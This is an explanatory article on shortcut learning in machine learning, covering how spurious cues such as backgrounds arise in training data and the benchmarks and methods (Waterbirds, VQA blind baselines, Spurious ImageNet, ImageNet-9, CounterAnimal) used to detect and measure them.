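# Datasets that find and reduce spurious cues in image classifiers, game agents and robots

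## What a spurious cue is and how a dataset creates one

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data, instead of what makes that answer right. Photographs of cows usually have grass in them, so a model trained on them can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of this from across the field. In one, a network detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from some hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

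A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the cue fails when conditions change. The feature that determines the answer, such as the animal in the picture, is the core feature.

### Cows and camels

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a label. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal weights a little at a time to reduce its average error over the whole collection. This is called empirical risk minimization. The procedure supplies only pictures and labels, with no definition of a cow or instruction to attend to the animal, so the classifier can learn to use any feature that lowers the average error.

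Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment. Most pictures of cows show green pasture, most pictures of camels show desert, and the trained network labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Some numbers help to explain why training counts this as a success. Take 1,000 pictures, and a classifier that uses only the background:

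| Group | Pictures | Background classifier's label | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cows on grass | 475 | cow | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | camel | 0% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | camel | 100% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | cow | 0% |

A group is all the cases that share one combination of label and cue. The 25 cows on sand and the 25 camels on grass are counterexamples, cases in which the cue and the right answer disagree. (Some researchers prefer the term "bias-conflicting samples", as in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025).)

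The background classifier gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right, or 95%, and it will get about 95% of any further pictures from the same source right. On a balanced set, with equal numbers in all four groups, its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance, because it scores 100% on two groups and 0% on the other two. A model's accuracy on the group where it does worst is called its worst-group accuracy, which here is 0% despite the 95% average on the original pictures.

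Suppose a second classifier ignores the background, uses the animal's shape and gets 94% right in every group. It is far better for most purposes, but its average error on these 1,000 pictures is higher than that of the classifier that relies on the background.

### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

Researchers usually test a classifier by holding back a random part of the data and measuring accuracy on it. A held-back set of 200 pictures from this collection would contain about 10 counterexamples, so the background classifier would again score about 95%.

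Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem by training a toy network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes were elsewhere. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Telling these rules apart requires an out-of-distribution test, one drawn from conditions that differ from those of the training data, because all three rules also fit new pictures from the same source.

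Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling removes evidence that could have exposed the cue. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's cow photographs and 90% of another's, the difference suggests that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow, but pooling and shuffling the two collections hides that difference.

Real networks show the same pattern, if less starkly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. It had labelled every training picture correctly, including those 56, but generalized poorly from the rare cases to new ones.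 The size of this gap depends a good deal on details. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas measured 88.5% on the worst group for an ordinary network of the same type on a corrected version of Waterbirds in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025).

### The independence condition

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, state in general form what has gone wrong in such data. Let u stand for the task-relevant factors, those that cause the right answer y, and v for all the other factors behind an observation. Shortcut learning arises when u and v are not independent in the training data:

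p(u, v) ≠ p(u) · p(v)

Because u determines y and v is correlated with u, v also predicts y. In the example, u is the animal and v is the ground. Half the pictures show cows and half show grass, so cows on grass would make up 25% of the collection if animal and ground were independent, but they make up 47.5%. Xing and colleagues measure this dependence by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. It is about 0.71 for the cow and camel collection and 0 for a balanced one.

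A confound is a spurious cue that varies together with the core feature in a dataset. (In the study of causation, the related word "confounder" has a narrower meaning, a common cause of two things.) *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the dependence to two origins. Some of it exists in the world, because cows graze and waterbirds spend their time near water. The rest comes from sampling. If every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label, though nothing in nature connects them. Researchers also plant confounds on purpose to study how models respond to them.

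Collecting more data from the same source does not remove a spurious cue. If the animal appears on its usual background in 95% of a source's pictures, the same will be true of about 95% of any ten thousand pictures taken from it. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets still have systematic biases.

### Why training favours the cue

A classifier that can learn shape may still rely on the background, even though shape determines the label in all 1,000 pictures and the ground does so in only 950. One possible reason is that shape is harder to extract. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as a very easy signal, and relying on it barely hurts the training score. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) models this in a numerical version of the cow and camel problem by making the background signal a hundred times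 as large as the animal's.

A classifier can rely on a spurious cue even when the core feature is easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which a simple linear rule can predict the label perfectly from the core feature alone. Linear classifiers still relied on the cue, through two mechanisms.

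One reason a classifier relies on the background is geometric. Given enough time, training tends towards the smallest weights that separate the examples with a fixed margin, and in real image data the necessary weights grow with the number of examples. Fitting all 1,000 pictures by shape therefore requires large weights. Putting some weight on the background fits 950 of them, so the shape weights only have to fit the remaining 50, and the total weight is smaller.

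The other mechanism acts early in training. At the start, all pictures affect the weights about equally, so the net change to the background weight is proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the share of pictures in which background and label agree. This is 0.9 at q = 0.95 and zero at q = 0.5. Later steps could reverse the change, but they shrink as the error falls, and the background's influence on the decision fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced dataset and copied the pictures in which cue and label agreed until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no information and did not change the geometry, but neural networks trained on the imbalanced set relied more on the cue. In these simple tasks, a linear classifier trained on data with neither imbalance provably does not rely on the cue.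 That is a good reason to work on the data, although the proof does not extend to deep networks.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small neural network whose training labels depend on whether two inputs match, a rule that no linear model can capture. A third input, the spurious cue, agrees with the label most of the time. The paper proves that the network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and that this then suppresses learning of the true rule. Accuracy tends to 100% where cue and label agree and to 0% where they disagree, even after the network has seen enough data to learn the rule had there been no cue. The proof assumes that the share of counterexamples shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, like the 5% of the cow and camel pictures, preliminary evidence is somewhat more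 hopeful and suggests that the network can eventually learn the rule, though it does not forget the cue.

### Classifiers, agents and robots

For an image classifier, a cue is anything in the picture that tends to appear with the label, such as a background, a texture or a photographer's tag.

An agent trained by reward learns by acting in an environment, often a game or a simulation, rather than from labels. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the agent learns a policy, a function from observations to actions. Here a cue is something that coincides with reward, such as the usual place of the goal. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin that always lies at the end of a level may learn to run to the end of the level. In a new level, such an agent can remain skilful while heading for the wrong thing, so the fault looks different from a wrong label.

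Robot policies often learn instead by imitating recorded demonstrations. The right answer y is then the movement, u includes the object's position and the written instruction, and v includes the camera's viewpoint and the background. If each task was recorded from its own camera angle, a robot can learn to identify the task from the angle and ignore the instruction. Earlier actions can also be spurious cues. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) discusses "copycat" driving. An expert's action usually resembles the one just before it, so a network can imitate the recordings closely by repeating the previous action, but it does badly when the driver needs to do something different.

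### Datasets for testing and datasets for training

A dataset built to test a model changes the relation between cue and answer without changing the model. It can be small and need not match real-world proportions, but it must contain enough counterexamples to measure accuracy on them. An ordinary test set of 200 cow and camel pictures would contain about five cows on sand, so one picture would change that group's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift from the training conditions, a well-defined intended answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle.

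A dataset built to train a model has to weaken the dependence between u and v while still teaching the task, which is usually the more expensive job. Deleting 900 of the 1,000 pictures would balance the groups at 25 each but leave very little to learn from. Raising each group to 475 would mean finding, photographing or generating 450 new pictures of cows on sand and 450 of camels on grass.

Some research datasets include both a training set and a test set, with a deliberate confound in the training set. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) pairs dog breeds with particular backgrounds in the training pictures and breaks or reverses the pairing in the test pictures. Researchers use such datasets to compare how well training methods resist a confound of known strength, rather than to train a useful classifier.

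### When context is evidence

Using the background is not always a mistake. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that such a correlation can still be stable and useful. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tide and the brightness of the night, so brightness helps predict the tide even though neither causes the other. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found that few papers rely on the causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalize, is one a human would not use, or causes social harm. Arjovsky and colleagues are concerned with generalization and call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

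On that view, whether a cue is spurious depends on the conditions of use. Suppose a blurred picture shows an animal on grass, with an outline three times as likely to come from a camel as from a cow. If 95% of animals stand on their usual ground, grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1, so the combined odds are 19 to 3 and "cow" is right about 86% of the time. If both animals are equally likely to stand on grass, the grass provides no evidence, and the best answer for the same picture is "camel", which is right 75% of the time.

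Janouskova and colleagues measured how backgrounds both help and mislead classifiers by cropping pictures down to the object. On ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, cropping lowered the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model trained to match pictures with text, from 82.1% to 77.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, cropping raised a conventional classifier's accuracy from 10.4% to 30.0%. Simply cropping to the centre of the picture raised it by only 3.4 points, so enlargement alone probably explains little of the improvement. For species of fungi, a classifier trained and tested on crops was 45.0% accurate, against 47.6% for one given whole pictures. The background may have helped because it shows the habitat, and fungi grow in particular habitats, but the cropping was also cruder on these pictures, which may explain some of the difference.

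Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found across 35 models that backgrounds can both help and harm classifiers. Removing an object's natural surroundings lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Accuracy was also 9 to 19 points lower when objects were pasted onto the least related backgrounds than onto the most related ones. Lynch and colleagues call a cue spurious when it is enough to trigger the label with no object in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues mention such a case, in which a network may label a lush, empty hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

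## Finding out which cues a trained model uses

The spurious cue in the cow and camel example was known in advance, but real datasets don't come with a list of such cues. Researchers therefore have to find out which cues a model relies on before they build new data. The methods below are ordered from least to most effort, and none of them finds every cue.

### Withholding the evidence

The easiest check is to hide the evidence that should determine the answer and measure how much accuracy remains. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, a blind baseline receives only the question. Any accuracy above chance therefore comes from the question's wording and from which answers are common.

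Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, tested models on VQA, then one of the most widely used datasets of questions about pictures. A model given only the questions scored 48.2%, and the best model that also saw the pictures scored 60.4%. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". "Yes" was so often right because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, and asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

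To fix this, the answers had to vary for each question, because if they were balanced only over the whole dataset, a model could still learn which answer goes with which opening words. Goyal and colleagues therefore showed workers a question with its picture and answer, plus 24 similar pictures, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question can be right about at most one picture in each such pair. On the new dataset, VQA v2, a retrained question-only model scored 43.0% and the best model that also saw the pictures scored 59.1%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 16. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions. For example, the collection may have no picture for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes". For about 9% of the questions, the new picture had the same answer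 as the old one.

The same check gave a worse result in embodied question answering, where an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and must find an object, such as a car, before answering a question about its colour. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested a simple classifier that averaged the word vectors of the question and never saw the house. It scored 50.3% on the first benchmark, EQA v1, according to the comparison in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019). The best navigating agent of 2018 scored 53.6% when it started ten moves from the object, but it did worse than the classifier when it started thirty moves away (46.2%) or fifty (44.3%).

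All but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and many had one dominant answer. A filter meant to prevent dominant answers had removed questions whose answers had a normalized entropy below 0.5, where 0 means the answer is always the same and 1 means all answers are equally common. That threshold is lenient, because a question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is right 89% of the time.

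Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, tested models with each input withheld in turn. Given both the question and the views along the correct route, the model answered 64.0% of EQA questions correctly. It scored 48.8% with the question alone and 44.2% with the views alone, since the colours and furniture in view narrow down the likely answers. On IQUAD V1, a similar benchmark with randomized scene arrangements, the question-only and views-only models both scored close to the 41.7% expected by chance, while the full model scored 88.3%. Thomason and colleagues recommend that researchers always test a model without vision and again without language, because either input alone can reveal the answer.

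Later benchmarks changed the questions, the houses or the scoring:

- Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering*, wrote yes/no questions that compare several objects or rooms, and raised the entropy threshold to 0.9, at which the commoner answer can be right at most 68% of the time. Question-only models then scored between 48% and 54%, about what a coin would.
- Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*, used scans of real homes and tested agents only in homes they had not seen. The shortcut shrank less here. The best question-only model scored 38.3% and the best sighted one 46.2%.
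- Wu and colleagues proposed scoring how far the agent moves towards the object as well as its answer, since a blind agent makes no progress. This measure turned out to have a blind baseline of its own. Wijmans and colleagues found that an agent that only ever moves forward does well, because the test first walks it part of the way along the shortest route and so often leaves it facing the right way.

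New benchmarks now routinely include blind runs, in which models answer without the images, but models can still score well this way. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six widely used benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. A small text-only model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored radiologists by more than 10% on held-out questions.

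A blind score can be too low, because it depends on how the researcher asks. Asadi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was markedly lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked as if the image were there. Training can also expose cues that an untrained blind model misses. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains a blind model on part of a benchmark's questions and tests it on the rest. On the template-based VSI-Bench, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. After the researchers removed questions based on these results, the blind score of a fine-tuned model fell from 44.7 to 32.0.

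Lucky guesses can exaggerate how well models do without visual input. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models gave the correct answer without the image for 46% of 4,751 image questions. This is a weak criterion, because five independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time. Repeating the test helps to rule out luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times.

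Even a reliable blind score describes the dataset more than the model. It shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the image uses it, since a model that answers "tennis" may well have recognized the racket. A blind score also cannot detect cues inside the picture, such as the grass under a cow.

### Searching a network for features that respond to the wrong thing

Researchers can find cues inside pictures by examining the trained network. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere* and turned the results into a test set, Spurious ImageNet.

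One method starts with an adversarially robust network, which has been trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. When an optimizer alters a picture to raise this network's score for a class, recognizable objects appear in the picture. Doing the same with an ordinary network produces noise.

Just before its output, this network reduces a picture to 2,048 numbers. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues took the weighted numbers for all training pictures of one class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pictures differ most from each other. The score for class k then splits exactly into one contribution per direction:

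score_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Different directions tend to pick out different subsets of the training pictures. For "hummingbird", one direction responded to red plastic bird feeders, which appear in about 15% of the class's training pictures.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, an optimizer altered a plain grey image to maximize that direction's contribution. For each class, the researchers kept the ten directions whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to that class. A person then looked at each direction's generated image, the five training pictures with the largest contribution, and heat maps of the areas responsible. The person marked the direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training pictures contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside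 the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

To confirm that these features matter in real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of them and searched the nine million OpenImages pictures for those with the largest contributions. They kept 75 pictures per feature. Two people had to agree that each picture contained the feature but not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to assign it to the class anyway. The classifiers labeled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures even showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

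The test scores a classifier on each class by the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, this is the chance that a random test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph of the feature alone. A classifier that ignores the feature should score 1, and one that cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart scores 0.5.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over 100 classes |
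| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust network used for the search | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA, first trained on other large image collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

The features came from a single robust network, but ordinary classifiers also responded to them, which suggests that the problem comes mostly from the training pictures. The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, and some of them, such as bird feeders, are cues for classes in the smaller ImageNet. That may be why training on the larger set first helps, though two classes remained badly affected: flagpoles, for which the cue is the US flag, and bookshops, for which it is a shop front.

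These scores are best used to compare classifiers. They don't show how often a feeder alone makes a classifier predict "hummingbird", because the researchers kept only pictures that at least two classifiers had misclassified. AUC also measures ranking, not the final label, so a classifier could label every empty feeder "hummingbird" and still score 1 if it was always more confident about real hummingbirds.

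The search can miss cues because it examines only ten directions per class and relies on a person to recognize what they show. A feeder is easier to recognize than a camera's colour balance or a faint texture. An earlier search inspected single neurons with looser criteria. It flagged 630 features in 357 classes but missed the hummingbird feeder.

### Removing one cue from matched pairs

Once researchers suspect a particular cue, they can test it directly. They make a copy of a picture that lacks the cue and is otherwise the same, run both versions through the classifier, and compare the scores. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write the effect of a cue q on a picture x as

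Δ = z(x) − z(x without q)

where z is the classifier's score for the class it chose for the original picture. A positive Δ means that the cue supported the prediction, even if the label stays the same without it. This makes the test more sensitive than counting wrong labels. It also costs more, since every picture needs a mask marking the cue and a clean edit. Wang and Lu mostly used datasets built from separate layers, where this is easy. In Waterbirds they could replace the background and leave the bird alone, and in UrbanCars they could change either the scene or an accompanying object without touching the car.

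In their paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" means removed inside the network while the cue stays in the picture. Editing the cue out of the picture does remove its effect, since Δ is defined as the change this edit causes. To remove the cue inside the network, the researchers replaced the internal values at the cue's location in a chosen layer with the values from the cue-free copy. They then measured what fraction of Δ this recovered.

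The swap undid most of the cue's effect in early layers. It did little in later layers, because information about the cue had already spread to other parts of the network. For 86% to 93% of the pairs, the swap stayed ineffective after a certain point, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The best correction before this point gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 percentage points higher than the best one after it. So a classifier may still use the background even if blanking out the background's location in a late layer changes nothing.

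The percentages cover only pairs in which removing the cue had already lowered the score by a set amount, so they don't measure how often classifiers rely on cues in general. The method also tests only cues that someone has thought of and can mark in the picture. Candidate cues can come from a network search or from a model's mistakes, as in the SpuriVerse benchmark. An edit can also change more than intended. Wang and Lu discarded pairs with visible artefacts or changes to other content, but subtler changes could still affect Δ.

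A more basic limit is that a large Δ shows only that the classifier uses a feature, not whether it should. For example, removing the bird from a Waterbirds picture would presumably lower the score as well.

### Why the data cannot say which feature is spurious

It might seem that a good enough statistical method could find the spurious features from the training data alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that this is impossible without further information or assumptions. Their example uses pictures of handwritten digits, each with one of two shapes, one of two colours and one of two labels. Shape and colour both predict the label imperfectly:

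| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Suppose the pictures come in equal numbers from two sources. In one case, shape determines the label, with 25% random errors in both sources, while colour matches the label in 80% of pictures from one source and 90% from the other. Shape is then the core feature and colour the spurious cue. In another case, colour determines the label, with 15% random errors in both sources, while shape matches the label in 80% of pictures from one source and 70% from the other, so colour is the core feature. In both cases, shape matches the label in 75% of the pooled pictures and colour in 85%, and all four rows of the table are the same, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two cases.

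Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested classifiers on new pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. A standard network relied on colour in both versions, scoring 80.1% where colour was the core feature and 14.5% where shape was. EIIL, a method meant to infer each picture's source from the pooled data, favoured shape and scored 17.8% and 67.2%. Each method did well only when the feature it favoured was the core one. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that predict the label equally well in every source. It scored 84.7% and 66.4% when the researchers recorded which source each picture came from.

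Lin and colleagues prove that the problem in this example is general. For any such pooled dataset in which a spurious feature accompanies the label, another causal history with different core features produces exactly the same data. Recording the source is one way to resolve the ambiguity. The date or place of each picture can sometimes be used instead, provided the relation between the spurious feature and the label varies with it.

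Another way to find out which cues a model uses is to intervene on its input. Bell and Wang point out that a relation between two variables is causal if changing one changes the other, and that a fixed dataset doesn't allow such a change. Editing the grass out of a cow photograph and checking whether the classifier's output changes shows whether the classifier uses the grass. To decide whether the grass is a spurious cue, someone also has to judge whether the animal in the edited picture is still a cow. That judgement is easy for cows, but it gets harder when the label is a diagnosis and the possible cue is a faint shadow on an X-ray.

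## Building test images that separate objects from their surroundings

Once a search has turned up a likely cue, such as the grass under a cow, the next job is to measure how much a classifier's accuracy depends on it. That takes pictures in which the object and its surroundings vary separately. Researchers get them in three ways: they cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto other backgrounds, they collect photographs of objects in unusual places, or they generate pictures from written descriptions. (Waterbirds and Spawrious control the background too, but they include training pictures with a planted confound. The tests here examine classifiers that someone has already trained.)

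Each method has a weakness. Pasting an object onto a new background leaves seams and other traces. Photographs of a cow on a beach and a cow in a field may differ in distance, angle and light as well as background. Generated images tend to be easy to classify, so researchers keep the ones that classifiers get wrong, and the score then measures accuracy on images selected for difficulty.

### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

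Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures per class. An algorithm traced the outline of each object, and people threw out test pictures with bad outlines. The researchers then made several versions of the test set:

- Mixed-Same puts each object on the background of a random picture from the object's own class.
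- Mixed-Rand takes the background from a random class, so that it carries no information about the label.
- Mixed-Next always takes the background from the next class on the list, so that it is consistently wrong.
- Only-BG-T has no object. A strip of background, repeated like tiles, covers the place where the object was.

From the first two versions they defined a measure of how much a classifier depends on the right kind of background:

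background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

It may seem simpler to compare Mixed-Rand with the original photographs. The scores of ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, show why that would mislead:

| Test pictures | Background | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Unchanged | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | From the object's own class | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | From a random class | 76.3% |

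Accuracy falls by 19.9 points from the original images to Mixed-Rand, which pastes each object onto a background from a random class. It falls by 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the object's own class, so most of the loss has a cause other than the background's class. Pasted objects have rough edges and keep bits of the old background. Both datasets share these faults, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels them and leaves a background gap of 6.0 points.

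In 2020 the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Newer models do much better on these pictures. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.9% on Mixed-Rand for a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions from the web. More data of the same kind does not seem to explain the improvement, because the gap hardly changed when Xiao and colleagues trained networks on sets ranging from a quarter of the size of ImageNet-9 to four times its size. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points.

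An average over random backgrounds is also a poor guide to the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network label the picture with the background's class.

Removing an object completely is difficult. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on background-only pictures, where guessing gives 11%. It had not been trained on backgrounds, so Xiao and colleagues suspect that it used the size of the patched area as a clue to the missing object. They filled the holes with crude tiling rather than with a neural network that fills them realistically, because such a network may have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

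### Grading the mismatch

ImageNet-9 places objects on either a matching background or a random one. ImageNet-OOC1k, which Bersch and colleagues built for their study of 35 models, grades how much the object and background mismatch.

The background scenes come from ImageNet-S, a collection of ImageNet photographs with accurate object outlines. A neural network filled the space left by each removed object, but it often repeated textures or left parts of the object behind. A person therefore selected the area to remove, ran the filling again where necessary, and kept only scenes that passed inspection. The resulting 1,137 empty scenes can be combined with 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes, giving about 14 million pairings.

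To say how badly an object fits a scene, Bersch and colleagues let the class of the object they had removed stand for the scene. The distance then runs between that class and the class of the newly pasted object. They took it from the last layer of trained classifiers, which holds a list of weights u for each class. Roughly speaking, the classifier picks the class whose weights best match the features it has extracted from the picture. For two classes i and j, the distance is

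D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as their directions diverge. The researchers put the distances from ten ImageNet classifiers on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all classes by their average distance from each scene's original class.

The main experiment used 953,862 pictures, made from 260 scenes and up to four objects from every class in the library. A program chose each object's size, position and brightness at random, regardless of distance. Average accuracy fell steadily as distance grew in all 35 models. The losses of 9 to 19 points given earlier, which average 14.5, are the differences between the nearest 25 classes and the farthest 25. Both groups of pictures contain pasted objects, so this comparison, like that of Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand, controls for the effects of pasting.

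Two more sets of images tested objects and scenes separately. Placing objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds caused the loss of 12 to 16 points mentioned earlier, with little difference between the three. When shown scenes with the object removed, six representative models named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object, roughly nine times the share expected by chance.

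A model can misclassify an image without overlooking the object. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into small patches and combines information from them. In some of its errors, many individual patches still pointed to the right class. In these cases, the right class was nearly always among the network's top five answers.

### Checking the scale for artifacts and circularity

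Something other than the mismatch could have caused the steady decline. Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the pasted objects, such as size, position and the complexity of the outline, and none changed much with distance. Differences between individual cut-outs mattered more, since some objects are hard to recognize on any background. Adjusting for these differences, placement, size and the difficulty of each scene reduced the average decline from 14.5 points to 9.9. So nearly a third of the raw loss probably reflects which objects were at which distance.

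A more serious worry is that the test may be circular, because the distances came from ten classifiers, eight of which were also among the 35 models tested. If this overlap caused the decline, those eight should have declined most. They lost 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for six related models that supplied no distances and 13.3 for 21 models from unrelated families.

The researchers also ranked the pictures by each classifier's own distances and compared the result with the other classifiers' rankings. For seven of the eight classifiers, the choice of ranking made an average difference of only 0.3 points. The eighth, ResNet-101, lost 24.3 points under its own ranking and 10.9 under the others. ResNet-101's ranking was also harder for the remaining 34 models, which lost 20.5 points under it.

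Finally, they built new scales from three networks trained on unlabeled images, adding only a last layer trained on the ImageNet classes. Average losses on these scales were 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points.

The result changed when distance was defined in other ways. When the researchers ranked classes by how alike their photographs looked, accuracy fell at first and then recovered, ending about 2 points above where it began. Distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, also gave a U-shaped curve. The original finding therefore applies to distance measured by how classifiers separate the classes. It does not show that classifiers do worse the stranger a scene looks to a person, and nobody has yet compared that measure with human judgement.

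The effect also depends on the kind of scene. Accuracy rose with distance for 76 of the 260 scenes, and these were more often man-made, such as rooms and roads. The scenes where it fell most were mostly natural. A test that uses only indoor backgrounds might find little effect, or the opposite one.

### Photographing objects in unusual places

ObjectNet, published in 2019, avoided pasting objects onto backgrounds by having people photograph household objects at home, with instructions on the background, the viewpoint and how to turn the object. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took 5,982 workers. It also reports that ResNet-101 was 67.7% accurate on ImageNet and 32.3% on ObjectNet, while a CLIP model with similar ImageNet accuracy (68.0%) scored 54.9% on ObjectNet. Because the photographs varied all three factors together, the overall drop in accuracy doesn't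 show how much the background caused.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal from existing photographs. Tests derived from ImageNet target the weaknesses of classifiers trained on ImageNet, so CLIP's good scores on these tests might only show that CLIP has different weaknesses. To look for those weaknesses, the researchers collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand, using labels such as snow, grass and water.

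They then ran one small CLIP model on all the photographs and kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's common group, and the one with the lowest became its uncommon group. The finished dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs in the common groups and 5,926 in the uncommon ones. For polar bears, the model was 97.6% accurate on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8% accurate against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

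The group names "common" and "uncommon" are slightly misleading, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups by accuracy and never counted how often each background occurs in CLIP's training data. This method also inflates the accuracy drop for the model they used to choose the groups. Its accuracy fell 30.2 points from the common to the uncommon group, while the drops for the other 20 CLIP models tested ranged from 9.4 to 24.2 points.

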